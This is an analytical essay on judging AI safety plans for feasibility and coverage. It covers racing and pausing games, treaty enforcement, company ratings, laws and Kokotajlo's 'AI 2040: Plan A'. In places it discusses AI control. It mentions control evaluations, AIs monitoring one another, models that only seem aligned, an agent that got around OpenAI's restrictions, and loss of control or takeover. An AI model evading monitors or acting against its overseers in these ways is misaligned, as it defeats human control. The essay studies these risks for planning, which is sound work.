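Plans often assign work to "the AI industry" or "the international community". Lawford-Smith contrasts a fruit-pickers' union, which can decide to pick a vineyard's grapes before they rot, with a set of individuals who have no way of deciding together. The AI industry is like those individuals because it has no body that can commit every developer, so a plan for the industry to pause assigns the job to no one who can carry it out. The planner has to create such a body first, for example by asking legislators to give a regulator the power to order a pause.

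A plan may also depend on its actors carrying out every step. Estlund discusses Professor Procrastinate, who ought to accept a book review and write it. If he accepted, he would never write it, so many philosophers think he should decline. Now suppose a plan merges all American AI companies into one national project so that the government can halt it when its models become dangerous. If the politicians who approve the merger would never order the halt, the merger would concentrate power without providing the intended safety. Before recommending the first step, a planner should check that it would be worth taking even if the second never happened.

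### A race between two players

BlueDot Impact's general rule is to avoid plans that require people to act significantly against their own interests. This is a sensible default, since someone who loses heavily from a plan will look for ways out of it. But whether a plan is in an actor's interests depends on what the actor believes and what others do, as a simple game shows.

Suppose two developers each decide whether to pause or race, with invented numbers for the payoffs. If both pause, each gets 5. If only one races, it gets 10 and the other gets nothing. If both race, each gets 2, because they compete away most of the gains. If either races, there is a probability p of a catastrophe that leaves both with −100 instead.

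Racing against a rival that has paused is worth 10 × (1 − p) − 100 × p, or 10 − 110p. This is more than the 5 from a mutual pause only if p is below 5/110, about 4.5%.

Now suppose the rival races regardless, and p is the same whether one developer races or two. Pausing is worth −100p, while racing is worth 2 × (1 − p) − 100p. Racing is better unless catastrophe is certain, so even a developer that puts the risk at 50% does better by racing.

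| What happens | Value to you if p is 2% | Value to you if p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 5 | 5 |
| You race, the rival pauses | 7.8 | −1 |
| You pause, the rival races | −2 | −10 |
| Both race | About 0 | −8.2 |

At a 2% risk, each developer does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer a mutual pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. At 10%, each does better by matching the other's choice. An agreement to pause would benefit both developers at either level of risk if both kept it. But keeping it goes against their interests at 2%, because each would gain by racing while the other paused. Neither has a reason to break it at 10%. Someone applying BlueDot's rule therefore has to find out what the developers believe about the risk before deciding whether the plan violates the rule.

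They also have to know how far each actor trusts the other. If the risk is 10%, a developer should pause if it sees more than a 23% chance that its rival will pause too. If the risk is 5%, it needs to be about 79% sure. Inspections that raised its confidence from 50% to 85% would therefore persuade it to pause at a 5% risk. At 10% it would have paused anyway, and at 2% it would race even with perfect inspections. The two actors also need similar beliefs about the risk. If one puts the risk at 2% and races, the other has a reason to race even if it puts the risk at 10%.

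Developers often argue that somebody else will build dangerous AI anyway. In this game the argument works because a second racer adds no risk. But if the rival alone brings a 10% risk and joining the race raises the total above about 11.8%, pausing unilaterally becomes the better choice. Two independent projects that each carry a 10% risk bring the total to 19%, well above that threshold. A company that uses the argument should explain why its own project adds so little risk.

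A plan can also change the rewards. At a risk of 2%, a fine worth more than 2.8 for not pausing would make pausing the better choice whatever the rival did. A legislature can impose such a fine on companies in its own country, but no institution can reliably impose one on the United States or China.

### Treaties without an outside enforcer

In *International Cooperation and the International Commons*, the economist Scott Barrett, who studies environmental treaties, explains that no third party can effectively enforce an agreement between countries. Treaties therefore have to be self-enforcing, which means each country must find it worthwhile to join, to comply and to punish others that don't.

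A country can usually withdraw from a treaty after giving notice. If it can leave without consequence, penalties for cheating are pointless, even though negotiators tend to worry about cheating. Barrett argues that a treaty that can deter countries from staying out can also deter cheating with no added burden, because the worst a cheating country would credibly do is behave like a non-member.

Punishment has to be credible, but it usually hurts the countries that impose it. Larger penalties hurt them more, which makes the threat harder to believe. Barrett concludes that cooperation is often hardest when countries would gain most from it, because they are then so tempted to free-ride that only large penalties would deter them.

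Barrett's best example of success is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Members threatened to stop trading in these chemicals with non-members. The threat was credible because members feared that production would otherwise move abroad. They also paid developing countries' costs, which made joining attractive and the threat fairer. When Russia looked likely to break the rules, the others hinted that they would restrict its trade, and this worked. The negotiators of the Kyoto Protocol on climate change concentrated on emission targets and gave little thought to participation or enforcement. He thinks they should have started by asking what kind of agreement they could enforce.

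Drafters of an AI treaty could follow his advice by choosing the penalty before the limit on training. The obvious penalty is loss of access to advanced chips. If members stopped building dangerous AI and the work moved to non-members, members would want to cut off the non-members' chips for their own safety, much as fear of losing production made the ozone threat credible. But the United States already restricts China's access to chips to stay ahead, and China has less to lose by refusing a treaty if it expects those restrictions to continue even if it joins. For the penalty to work, the United States would have to be willing to sell China more chips if it complied.

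Feasibility also depends on how many countries must cooperate. If two countries expect to keep dealing with each other, the prospect of future retaliation can sustain cooperation. Barrett notes that with three or more countries that can renegotiate, full cooperation may be impossible. According to VoxEU's *global environmental problems need regional solutions*, Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, predicted that international environmental agreements would either have many members but require little of them, or require a lot but have few members. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* cites as a success a treaty on North Pacific fur seals with only four members.

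Trump has suggested that no country is close to the United States and China in AI. If he is right, a deep agreement between the two is more feasible than experience with climate treaties suggests. This may change, because cheaper training and open-weight models will bring other countries into the field.

Limits on AI would also be harder to enforce than limits on fur seal hunting in one respect. If a country catches too many seals, it gains one good season and the others can retaliate the next year, but a country that secretly builds superintelligence might be too strong for anyone to punish. Inspectors would therefore have to detect the project well before it finished.

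### How feasibility changed in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development unilaterally if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under its new policy, it wouldn't pause without a significant lead over its competitors. In the game, a developer that expects its rivals to race would make the same choice.

By the autumn, companies were more willing to talk about slowing down together. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer, and stopped more work on its most capable models in September after another agent got around its restrictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that month, Amodei called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to having the outside evaluators, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match that commitment.

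The pauses show that a leading company can stop valuable work when its own models frighten it. They provide much less evidence that a company would stop for years, or because a rival's models looked dangerous. On 29 September, six technology companies also signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so it leaves the rewards for racing almost unchanged.

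In late September, Washington and Beijing also agreed to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The American statement calls it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. In mid-November the incident channel still wasn't working and officials were relying on direct contact with each other, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026).

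Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decisions made with AI. Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to the Chinese state news agency, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). But neither side put the military agreement in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

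This is probably a shallow agreement in Barrett's sense. Under it, each leader keeps authority he presumably wants anyway. Neither country could easily check whether an officer in the other had really considered a strike or just approved a machine's recommendation. Seven weeks earlier, the United States had announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand its military use of AI and drones.

The less dramatic plans may matter more. Before the summit, Bessent said the two sides would discuss sharing ways to test advanced AI. If American and Chinese scientists ran the same tests and got the same alarming results, both governments' estimates of the risk might rise together, which in the game can give both a reason to keep to a mutual pause. But Frudd quotes Bessent as saying publicly "We must stay ahead" and Trump as saying "whoever wins SI wins". A Chinese official who heard this would have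 little reason to expect an American pause.

In September, the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) also advised readers in its headline not to count the two leaders out. Both pieces of advice still seemed about right in late November. The two governments now held talks about AI risk as a normal practice, which a planner could not have assumed a few years earlier, but neither had agreed to give up anything it wanted.

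### A rule that companies would resist

*A Narrow Path*, the proposal for a 20-year halt on superintelligence, would bar AIs from improving other AIs. The rule is meant to keep AI research from becoming too fast for people to supervise. Developers could still use AI to correct typos or write trivial functions, but it could not play "a major role" in AI research.

starship006 (2024), a pseudonymous critic, accepts most of the plan's other safety conditions but expects companies to fight this one, because it interferes with research, their basic work. The boundary is also fuzzy. Programmers often have an AI draft a function and then edit it, and it is unclear how much time this has to save before the AI's role becomes major. The critic expects the rule to be either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful. The post recommends plans that impose moderate costs on developers and centre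 on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards would hold even if a model tried to get around them.

Companies would very likely resist the rule, as predicted, and they would lose more under it now than in 2024. Anthropic thinks its AI might do the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and the rule would forbid that. But many laws pass despite company resistance, and companies would have less to fear from a rule that bound all their competitors too. For legislators, company resistance is a soft constraint that they may be able to overcome.

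The fuzzy boundary is the more serious problem, because inspectors can't enforce a limit they can't recognise. The drafters could replace it with a measurable limit, such as a cap on the compute that a company's AI agents may use for research. Companies would still object, but both they and the inspectors would know what the rule required.

### Whether a plan is worth attempting

A plan with a small chance of success may still be the best one to attempt. To compare plans, we need to combine feasibility with sufficiency, and to include what happens if the attempt fails:

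Chance of a good outcome if people attempt the plan = P(carried out) × P(good if carried out) + P(not carried out) × P(good if the attempt fails)

Suppose a modest plan depends on companies accepting outside audits, and an ambitious one depends on governments agreeing to a verified worldwide pause. The numbers in the table are invented.

| Plan | Carried out | Good if carried out | Good if the attempt fails | Overall |
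|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 70% | 50% | 40% | 47% |
| Ambitious, failure does no harm | 20% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Ambitious, failure does harm | 20% | 90% | 30% | 42% |
| Ambitious, failure leaves something useful | 20% | 90% | 45% | 54% |

The ambitious plan is slightly better than the modest one if failure does no harm, even though people are much less likely to carry it out. It is worse if a failed attempt does damage, for example because one country paused and the other used the time to overtake it. Its value is highest if a failed attempt still leaves something useful, such as trained inspectors and a tested way to monitor data centres. In this example, the better plan depends on the consequences of failure, which planners rarely say much about.

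The last probability should also account for what people do after a plan fails. If campaigners could fall back on the modest plan after the ambitious one failed, and the modest plan still had a 47% chance of a good outcome, trying the ambitious plan first would give about a 56% chance overall. That optimistically assumes they would lose no time or goodwill from the failure.

Nobody knows these probabilities well enough for a difference of three percentage points to matter. It may be easier to work out how feasible the ambitious plan must be to beat the modest one. If the ambitious plan's failure would do harm, people must have more than about a 28% chance of carrying it out. Two planners may find it easier to agree on whether the chance is above 28% than on an exact figure.

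The formula also assumes that a plan is either carried out in full or not at all. Governments often carry out only part of a plan, and the Professor Procrastinate case shows that this can be worse than doing nothing. A careful planner would add a separate line for each stage at which the work might stop.

### Whether the test favours timid plans

Someone who applies the feasibility test strictly will tend to approve whatever companies and governments already intend to do. Estlund warns in *Utopophobia* that banning utopian thinking from political philosophy could have a "chilling effect". Southwood worries that mistaken ideas about feasibility lead people to settle for too little and make excuses for the status quo. Lawford-Smith notes that a few hundred years ago someone might have asked whether abolishing slavery was feasible.

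Calling a plan infeasible can also help make it infeasible. In the game with a 10% risk, a government should pause if it thinks there is more than a 23% chance that its rival will pause. If respected analysts persuade it to lower its estimate from 30% to 20%, it will race, and the analysts will appear to have been right.

This is a strong objection to using feasibility as a pass or fail test, particularly if any conflict with an actor's interests counts as failure. It is much weaker if feasibility is one number in the formula, where a large enough benefit can make up for a small chance of success. Lawford-Smith treats feasibility this way, and thinks an option with low feasibility is sometimes worth pursuing because success would be so good.

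Still, the comparison with slavery should not reassure planners too much, because abolitionists campaigned for generations, and people who expect powerful AI within a few years can't wait that long for opinion to change. An ambitious plan has to include the steps that would make its later demands feasible in time. Lawford-Smith can't speak Portuguese, but she can enrol in a class. Similarly, the United States and China can't verify a pause today, but each could let the other's inspectors into a single data centre to find out what the inspectors miss. A plan that starts with such inspections is more feasible than one that demands a worldwide pause next year, even if both aim for the same treaty.

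## What it means for a plan to be encompassing

A sufficient plan can't be missing anything it needs, so BlueDot's fourth criterion, that a plan should be encompassing, seems redundant.

Strictly speaking, a sufficient plan is already encompassing, but people often judge a plan sufficient because they assume that everyone outside it will behave well. Suppose a plan calls for American AI companies to secure their model weights and test every model until 2030. To use invented numbers, a reader who thinks mainly about those companies might give the plan a 90% chance of success. That figure assumes that developers in other countries take similar care and that somebody takes over in 2030. If there is only a 30% chance that both happen, and the plan has a 40% chance of success otherwise, its overall chance is 55%. The reader may have judged the measures correctly but overlooked the work left to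 people who never agreed to do it. Checking whether the plan is encompassing helps to find that work.

A plan can also be encompassing but insufficient. A permanent requirement for every AI developer in the world to fill in a yearly risk questionnaire would cover all actors, countries and periods, but would probably achieve very little.

A plan can reach every actor without giving each one a role. BlueDot notes that the supply of computing hardware is extremely concentrated, so harmful actors might be easy to cut off. If a few chip makers and their governments refused to supply unlicensed data centres, they could restrain hundreds of developers who didn't know about the plan. The plan would still need other measures for chips people already own and for models small enough to run on them.

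### Actors, places, time and refusal

BlueDot's questions about coverage can be summarized as four: whom do the plan's actions reach, in which jurisdictions, for how long, and what happens to those who refuse?

To check whether a plan covers the relevant actors, a planner can start by listing everyone who could cause a particular harm. A dangerous AI agent might come from a leading company, a start-up that builds on another company's model, an army, a criminal gang or a hobbyist. A planner who works at a leading company may well consider only leading companies.

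A developer who dislikes a rule in one jurisdiction could move to another. If a country without the rule has enough electricity and chips, the rule may only move the danger there.

BlueDot wants coverage to last "until we're in a safe state" rather than until a fixed date. Planners can't sensibly assign tasks for 2060, but they can create an inspectorate whose powers continue until a successor is ready. Anyone whose plan ends in 2030 needs a reason to think the danger will be over by then.

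Those who refuse to take part in a plan don't all matter equally. A country with no AI industry can stay out of a treaty without doing much harm, unless it invites developers whom the treaty has driven out of other countries. How much a refuser matters can also change over time. Suppose a refuser has one sixteenth of the compute needed to train a dangerous model, and better methods halve that requirement every year. It will be able to train one in four years without buying more chips, so a plan that ignores it today has to include a way to deal with it that will work by then.

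### What Google DeepMind leaves to others

Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, set out how Google DeepMind means to build AGI without causing harm on a scale that matters to humanity as a whole. They name four areas of risk:

- Misuse: a user tells the AI to do something harmful, against the developer's intent.
- Misalignment: the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer didn't intend.
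- Mistakes: the AI causes harm without realising it, for example by overloading a power line that needs maintenance.
- Structural risks: many people, organisations or AI systems interact in a harmful way that nobody could have prevented by changing one person or one system.

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" addresses misuse and misalignment. It leaves out mistakes on the grounds that ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and staged deployment, should make severe accidents much less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment. It leaves out structural risks because these often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't easily provide.

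Both are sensible reasons for a company deciding how to use its researchers. But structural risks, which Shah and colleagues call "a much bigger category", are out of scope because they are hard for a developer to address. A plan for the world would have to make someone else responsible for them. Shah and colleagues agree that technical work is only half of what is needed and that effective governance has to complement it.

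The four areas that Shah and colleagues define don't cover the head of an AI company using obedient AI to seize power. The AI would be doing what its developer intended, so this would be neither misuse nor misalignment by their definitions. It also wouldn't be a mistake, and it wouldn't be structural because stopping one person could have prevented it. They say the areas aren't exhaustive, so the gap doesn't contradict their claims, but people inside a company are probably less likely than outsiders to notice it.

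The approach is also limited in time. It covers AI that matches the top 1% of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, which Shah and colleagues think could plausibly arrive by 2030. They leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work because they expect to see more powerful systems coming and to test their methods along the way. That depends on AI improving without large jumps relative to increases in compute and research effort. But they also find it plausible that AI will automate research and greatly speed up progress. In that case, the work they defer could become urgent within months of AI passing the level their approach covers. They suggest that AI might then take on more of the safety work.

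*We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* calls this plan the best its author knew of from a leading AI company, but lists eight conditions it depends on. One is that years from now Google will devote enough compute to alignment research, even if it could use that compute more profitably. No technical method can ensure this. A wider plan would need someone outside the research team, such as a regulator, who could require the company to do so.

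### What the ratings of companies measure

Several groups have graded companies' risk policies, often called frontier safety frameworks. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) was written when only four companies had published one and another 13 had promised to. It proposes seven criteria and 21 indicators, with grades from A to F. One indicator is whether a clear causal path leads from the framework's measures to an acceptable level of risk. This is close to BlueDot's test of sufficiency but covers only risk from the company's own systems.

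*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34% and Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would reach only 54%. Stelling and colleagues add that low scores may be natural in such a young field, since the other industries have had decades of practice. The scores are based on what companies wrote down, which may differ from what their staff do.

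Some of the results concern coverage. Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for risks that nobody has identified yet. Several also measure their risk relative to their competitors', so the whole industry could lower its standards without any company appearing to fall behind.

In the Future of Life Institute's newer *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, seven experts graded nine companies using 37 indicators. Anthropic came first with a C+. Four companies (Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai) had published no framework. The index also covers matters other than frameworks, such as military contracts, lobbying and support for outside researchers. No company scored above D+ for existential safety, which includes companies' strategies for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The evidence stops on 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging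 Face.

eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* recommends using the grades mainly to compare how companies govern themselves. That is a fair description of all these ratings. The measures listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, such as schedules for testing models and rules for updating the policy, are also mostly things a company does within its own walls.

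Most companies could therefore get good grades while the world's defences still had a serious gap. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12 careful companies each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe this year, and a 13th, unrated company has a 5% chance. If the risks are independent, the total is about 6.1%. Halving the risk at all 12 careful companies would lower the total only to 5.6%, while halving it at the 13th would lower it to 3.7%. Better frameworks at the leading companies are still worth having, particularly since those companies build the most capable models, but a planner should also find out who is missing from the ratings.

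AI companies recognize that they depend on one another. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have expressed support for being able to slow or pause AI development. The Future of Life Institute points out that they would do this only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on terms everyone could verify. As of the July index, nobody had promised to pause first, and the proposals didn't specify what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would decide. A company can reasonably refuse to pause alone, but a plan that includes a joint pause has to assign somebody to arrange it.

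### How far the laws reach

Unlike the White House accord, laws can bind companies that would never volunteer. Stelling and colleagues describe two laws that refer to safety frameworks.

| Law | Who has duties | What they must do | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose AI that poses systemic risk | Meet the Act's obligations, for example by signing a code of practice and giving the EU AI Office a framework that meets its criteria | What developers do if they stay out of the EU |
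| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Publish a framework that also covers models they use internally, or face fines of up to $1 million per violation of it | What counts as a violation, and what smaller developers do |

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and the Future of Life Institute lists Illinois's SB 315 among other state laws in force or on the way. With laws in more states, developers will find it harder to avoid American rules by moving within the United States, but these laws do little about developers with no business there. Such developers may still face other rules. In China, for example, national laws, local regulations and technical standards shape what AI companies do and disclose.

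Even a company that a law clearly covers may do little about safety. Mistral, the top European AI company, came last in the July index although the EU is a leader in AI safety regulation. This is weaker evidence against the EU's law than it seems, because the index relies mainly on public information and the code of practice has companies send their frameworks to a regulator. But a planner should still check whether anyone enforces a law before treating its whole jurisdiction as covered.

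Laws about developers also leave out some of the people a plan most needs to cover. A regulator can hardly use these laws to stop a foreign army's secret project, or someone at home who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model.

### Why a complete list is hard to build

A planner might respond to these gaps by trying to list everything. Jones and his colleagues at BlueDot tried to do this in a bottom-up analysis that turned about five risks into 125 steps. Defining the concrete harm from each risk first helped a great deal. After looking for ways to block every step, they planned to pick the smallest set of measures that would cover everything.

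The team first had trouble choosing which risks to analyse. They tried MIT's repository of AI risks, found it unsuitable, reviewed more than 30 other resources and settled on an article by BlueDot itself. The measures suggested for each step then belonged to very different professions. For the step in which a terrorist group forms and raises money, the suggestions ranged from giving people a sense of purpose, so that fewer become radicalised, to improving every organisation's cybersecurity. Chatbots could write a passable first draft of this analysis, but only with a lot of guidance.

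Picking the final set of measures was even harder. Some measures conflicted directly, and others worked on different timescales or needed institutions that couldn't exist together. The number of possible conflicts also grows much faster than the list. A hundred measures form 4,950 pairs and a thousand form 499,500, too many to check by hand. The method also favoured small fixes for single steps over larger changes that might solve several problems at once.

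*How to construct a good AI safety plan*, BlueDot Impact's working notes from December 2024, shows that the team had worried about this in advance. One criterion for choosing a method was to avoid trying to "boil the oceans", or at least to have a plan for doing so. After the bottom-up attempt, the team found it easier to start with broad measures against a whole category of risk, make them more specific, and then test them on particular cases.

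Working from the top down makes priorities clearer, but planners may overlook an unusual scenario. They can partly make up for this by assigning someone to keep looking for risks and actors that the plan has missed. Stelling and colleagues found that almost no company promises to do this, even for its own models.

### One plan or a playbook

Some people want the whole AI safety field to work from a single comprehensive, public plan. They worry that many separate projects could succeed and still leave AI unsafe. For example, one group might invent a reliable way to control AI agents, and another might persuade the US and Chinese governments to promise responsible development, but the danger would remain if nobody made developers adopt the control method. With a shared plan, funders could see that too few people were working on adoption. The first version would probably have serious flaws,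 but people could start working on them once they were public.

A single plan also has drawbacks. If everyone commits to it too early, the field may abandon a strange idea that would have turned out best. Researchers can't easily change specialities when the plan changes. Some details should also stay secret. For example, a public account of how inspectors look for hidden chips would help the people hiding them.

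Holden Karnofsky prefers what he calls a playbook, a set of measures that people can try in parallel, doing more of whatever works. In *A Playbook for AI Risk Reduction (focused on misaligned AI)*, he explains that a plan suits a goal like starting a company, which won't happen unless somebody achieves several specific things. He doesn't think AI risk is like that, because he sees a nontrivial chance that humanity avoids an AI takeover even if the field working on AI risk hardly grows. He favours measures that help even if they only partly succeed, help more if they succeed further, and remain useful if people neglect the others. For example, better security could delay the theft of a dangerous model by months, which would be valuable even if alignment research were going badly. He thinks most people can reasonably choose whichever measures suit them.

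Some of Karnofsky's measures look more like plans when he describes their best outcomes. In his best case for safety standards, a few companies start by following voluntary rules. Governments then hire the people who wrote them and make the rules official, and the United States enforces them abroad by means ranging from threats of sanctions to cyberwarfare. This sequence has worldwide reach and includes severe measures against countries that refuse. It also needs much more than each person choosing work that suits them. The playbook is about misaligned AI, so it doesn't cover how to prevent a coup.

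Whether a plan or a playbook is better depends largely on how the measures combine. Suppose humanity has a 40% chance of a good outcome, and each of four measures would add five percentage points. Neglecting one measure lowers the chance by only five points, and people can work on the rest without much coordination. But suppose a good outcome requires four separate successes, each 80% likely if people work on it and 20% likely if they don't. Working on all four gives a 41% chance and neglecting just one reduces it to 10%, so somebody has to make sure that all four are covered.

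Some AI safety work is useful on its own, and some depends on other work. A commenter on *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* suggests publishing more stories and essays in which AI behaves well, in the hope that models trained on them will behave better. The commenter expects only a small effect, but the idea is cheap and interferes with nothing else, so people can try it without waiting for a grand plan. In contrast, an alignment method and a law that makes developers use one are each worth much less without the other. Karnofsky's approach is best for measures like the stories, but a playbook limited to them would leave out some of the most important work.

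### Whether partial plans can add up to full coverage

An obvious compromise is to require the field's combined work to cover everything, while letting each contribution stay narrow. BlueDot's definition of a plan allows this, since contributors may do quite different things as long as their work fits together under one overall direction. It would also make little sense to require an expert on DNA screening to write about military AI.

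Chance alone may not produce full coverage. Suppose a good outcome requires ten jobs, and 30 organisations each choose one at random. There is about a 37% chance that at least one job is left undone, even though there are three organisations for every job. Real organisations don't choose at random, which can make gaps more likely. If a job is so dull or unpopular that each organisation has only a 2% chance of choosing it, there is about a 55% chance that nobody does it. If people choose by personal fit, the same jobs will tend to stay empty year after year.

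Somebody therefore has to track the necessary jobs and who is doing them. The Future of Life Institute already grades AI companies twice a year. A similar index could grade jobs, such as verifying a pause or securing small hospitals' computers, and give an F to any that nobody has taken on.

Planners with narrow plans can help by stating what they leave out and whom they expect to do it. Shah and colleagues are unusually clear about what they leave out. Naming who should do the rest is harder, and "governments should handle structural risks" is too vague to count. A planner who names a particular ministry can at least check whether it has the staff and legal power, and may find that it doesn't.

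A narrow plan should also be complete within its own subject. *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans* proposes that governments make companies plan for a list of possible futures, including different speeds of AI progress. A company's security plan should cover what the company will do if its models improve twice as fast as expected, or if it goes bankrupt and an unknown buyer wants the weights, but it doesn't need to cover how to restrain a foreign army.

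Even if every job has an owner, the owners may work against each other. One group might spread open-weight models while another campaigns to ban them. A list of jobs would show both as covered, even though each was undoing the other's work. A funder can stop paying for work and a legislature can forbid it, but no one has the authority to settle such disputes for the whole field. People will usually have to persuade each other, which is easier if they publish how they think the parts should fit together, even if each of them will carry out only one.

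## The criteria applied to AI 2040: Plan A and its rivals

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) is detailed enough to test against BlueDot's main criteria. The forecasting group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario that ended in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. Plan A is also a scenario, but it describes what the group thinks should happen. In it, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, each checks that the other complies, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030.

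Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors, explained the plan in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an interview recorded in late July. He is trying to solve five problems, which he ranks from most to least worrying:

1. Loss of control.
2. Concentration of power in a few companies or one government.
3. A world war, started by countries that fear a rival's superintelligence.
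4. The loss of nearly all jobs, and of the political influence that comes with them.
5. Misuse by terrorists, criminals and small rogue states.

This list includes BlueDot's three risks and two that its checklist leaves out.

### The four principles

The plan's first principle is to buy time. Governments would forbid companies from using AI to automate AI research at full speed. In the scenario, governments reach a deal in 2029, and AI improves gradually until the mid-2030s, when it matches top human experts in nearly every profession. Governments then halt further improvement while huge numbers of these AIs work on alignment. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the plan's authors, suggested a similar pause in reply to Bowman's *The Checklist*.

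The second is total research transparency. Data centres that train AI would publish logs of what they do, including the design of each model, the training methods and the alignment techniques. Data centres that serve customers would stay private, and companies wouldn't have to release their models' weights.

The third principle, spreading AI widely, mostly follows from the first two. If nobody can race ahead and everyone can read the research, companies in other countries will catch up.

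The fourth is to keep progress reversible. Compute would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal collapsed, a new race would go faster than the old one. Kokotajlo therefore wants countries to be able to destroy any data centres built after the deal began.

Life would still change extremely fast. In the scenario, the economy grows by about 85% in 2032–33, and governments later cap compute and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. Revenue from the caps pays for a citizens' dividend, which people need because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37.

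### How each side would check the other

The checks work only if dangerous AI needs a lot of compute. Kokotajlo estimates that large data centres hold about 99% of the compute useful for AI progress. Each country would declare its sites and let the other inspect them. According to 80,000 Hours, the first monitoring hardware would cost less than $10 billion, and monitoring would add perhaps 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

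Because the training logs would be public, rival companies and foreign governments could spot a forbidden experiment almost at once. Kokotajlo prefers this to monthly visits from government auditors, which would leave a company up to a month to misbehave. Some of his co-authors thought ordinary auditing would probably be enough.

He proposes two ways to destroy new data centres without much bloodshed. New American chips could require a regular code from China to keep working, and new Chinese chips could require one from the United States. The two countries could also build their new data centres abroad, for example American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada, where the rival could seize them. The owners would presumably wreck the chips before the rival's troops arrived. This would be very expensive, but less likely to start a world war than missiles aimed at Virginia. If Canada refused,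 another country might accept in return for money and some influence over AI.

Most disputes would stop well short of the destruction of data centres. Suppose a Chinese company starts work on AI that learns continually on the job, which could break existing alignment techniques. American researchers would see the logs and raise the alarm. If the Chinese regulator refused to act, the United States could threaten tariffs or other ordinary penalties. It would destroy data centres only if it were frightened enough to accept losing its own new ones in return.

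### Whether the plan would prevent a loss of control

During the slowdown, AIs from different companies would monitor one another, while testers looked for ways past the monitors. Researchers would use cleaner training data and better tools for reading models' internal activity to make expert-level AIs honest. Nobody could guarantee that these AIs would stay honest in new situations, so the AIs would spend the pause looking for more reliable methods, perhaps even mathematical proofs. Kokotajlo thinks that people alone would probably need more than a decade to find such methods, but that a billion honest AIs thinking 100 times as fast might plausibly succeed in a few years. If they failed, governments could extend the pause.

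Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is very pessimistic about alignment, expect the plan to go wrong earlier. As Kokotajlo describes their view, decision makers would approve AIs that only seemed aligned, so the plan would never get its workforce of honest AIs. His own biggest worry is similar, that regulators will approve something dangerous, although the plan gives them more time, more information and rival companies eager to point out each other's mistakes. He thinks any plan to build superintelligence has this weakness, and that people who find it unacceptable should favour a shutdown.

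A collapse of the deal would be dangerous too. If compute doubled every year from 2029, there would be 16 times as much by 2033. If research speed rose in proportion, which probably exaggerates the effect, a race that would have taken a year in 2029 would take just over three weeks in 2033.

Destroying the new data centres would prevent this, but a country might decide against it. Tom Davidson, a co-author of *AI-enabled coups*, points out that the threat is weaker than nuclear deterrence. If China broke the deal, the United States could keep its own compute by not retaliating. Kokotajlo replies that this loss is deliberately large, because governments shouldn't destroy data centres over a trade dispute. But he admits that if a rival's project looked probably safe, other countries might be "too chicken" to stop it.

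This problem gets worse as the economy comes to depend on AI. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a country fears a catastrophe that would do it 100 units of harm, and that destroying everyone's new compute would prevent it. If losing its own new compute would do the country 10 units of harm in 2031, it should destroy the compute once it puts the risk of catastrophe above 10%. If the loss would do 40 units of harm by 2036, the threshold would be 40%. Kokotajlo counts the growing harm from a collapse as a reason for countries to keep the deal, but that growing harm also makes them less willing to punish a country that breaks it.

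Davidson suggests allowing better algorithms and limiting new compute instead. If the deal collapsed, countries would then have to spend time building data centres before they could race at full speed. Kokotajlo calls this "a very reasonable alternative", but prefers his own version for three reasons:

- Nobody can uninvent an algorithm.
- A new kind of AI is more likely to break existing safeguards than extra copies of a familiar kind.
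- A safe method might need ten times as much compute as an unsafe one, which is affordable only if there is plenty.

Kokotajlo's version is probably safer if countries really would destroy the data centres, and Davidson's if they wouldn't.

Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if the world follows Plan A, though he says his co-authors' figures differ. He compares this to playing Russian roulette with everyone. The plan would therefore fail almost any threshold that people apply to other dangerous technologies. It does much better than the present course, on which Kokotajlo thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on people.

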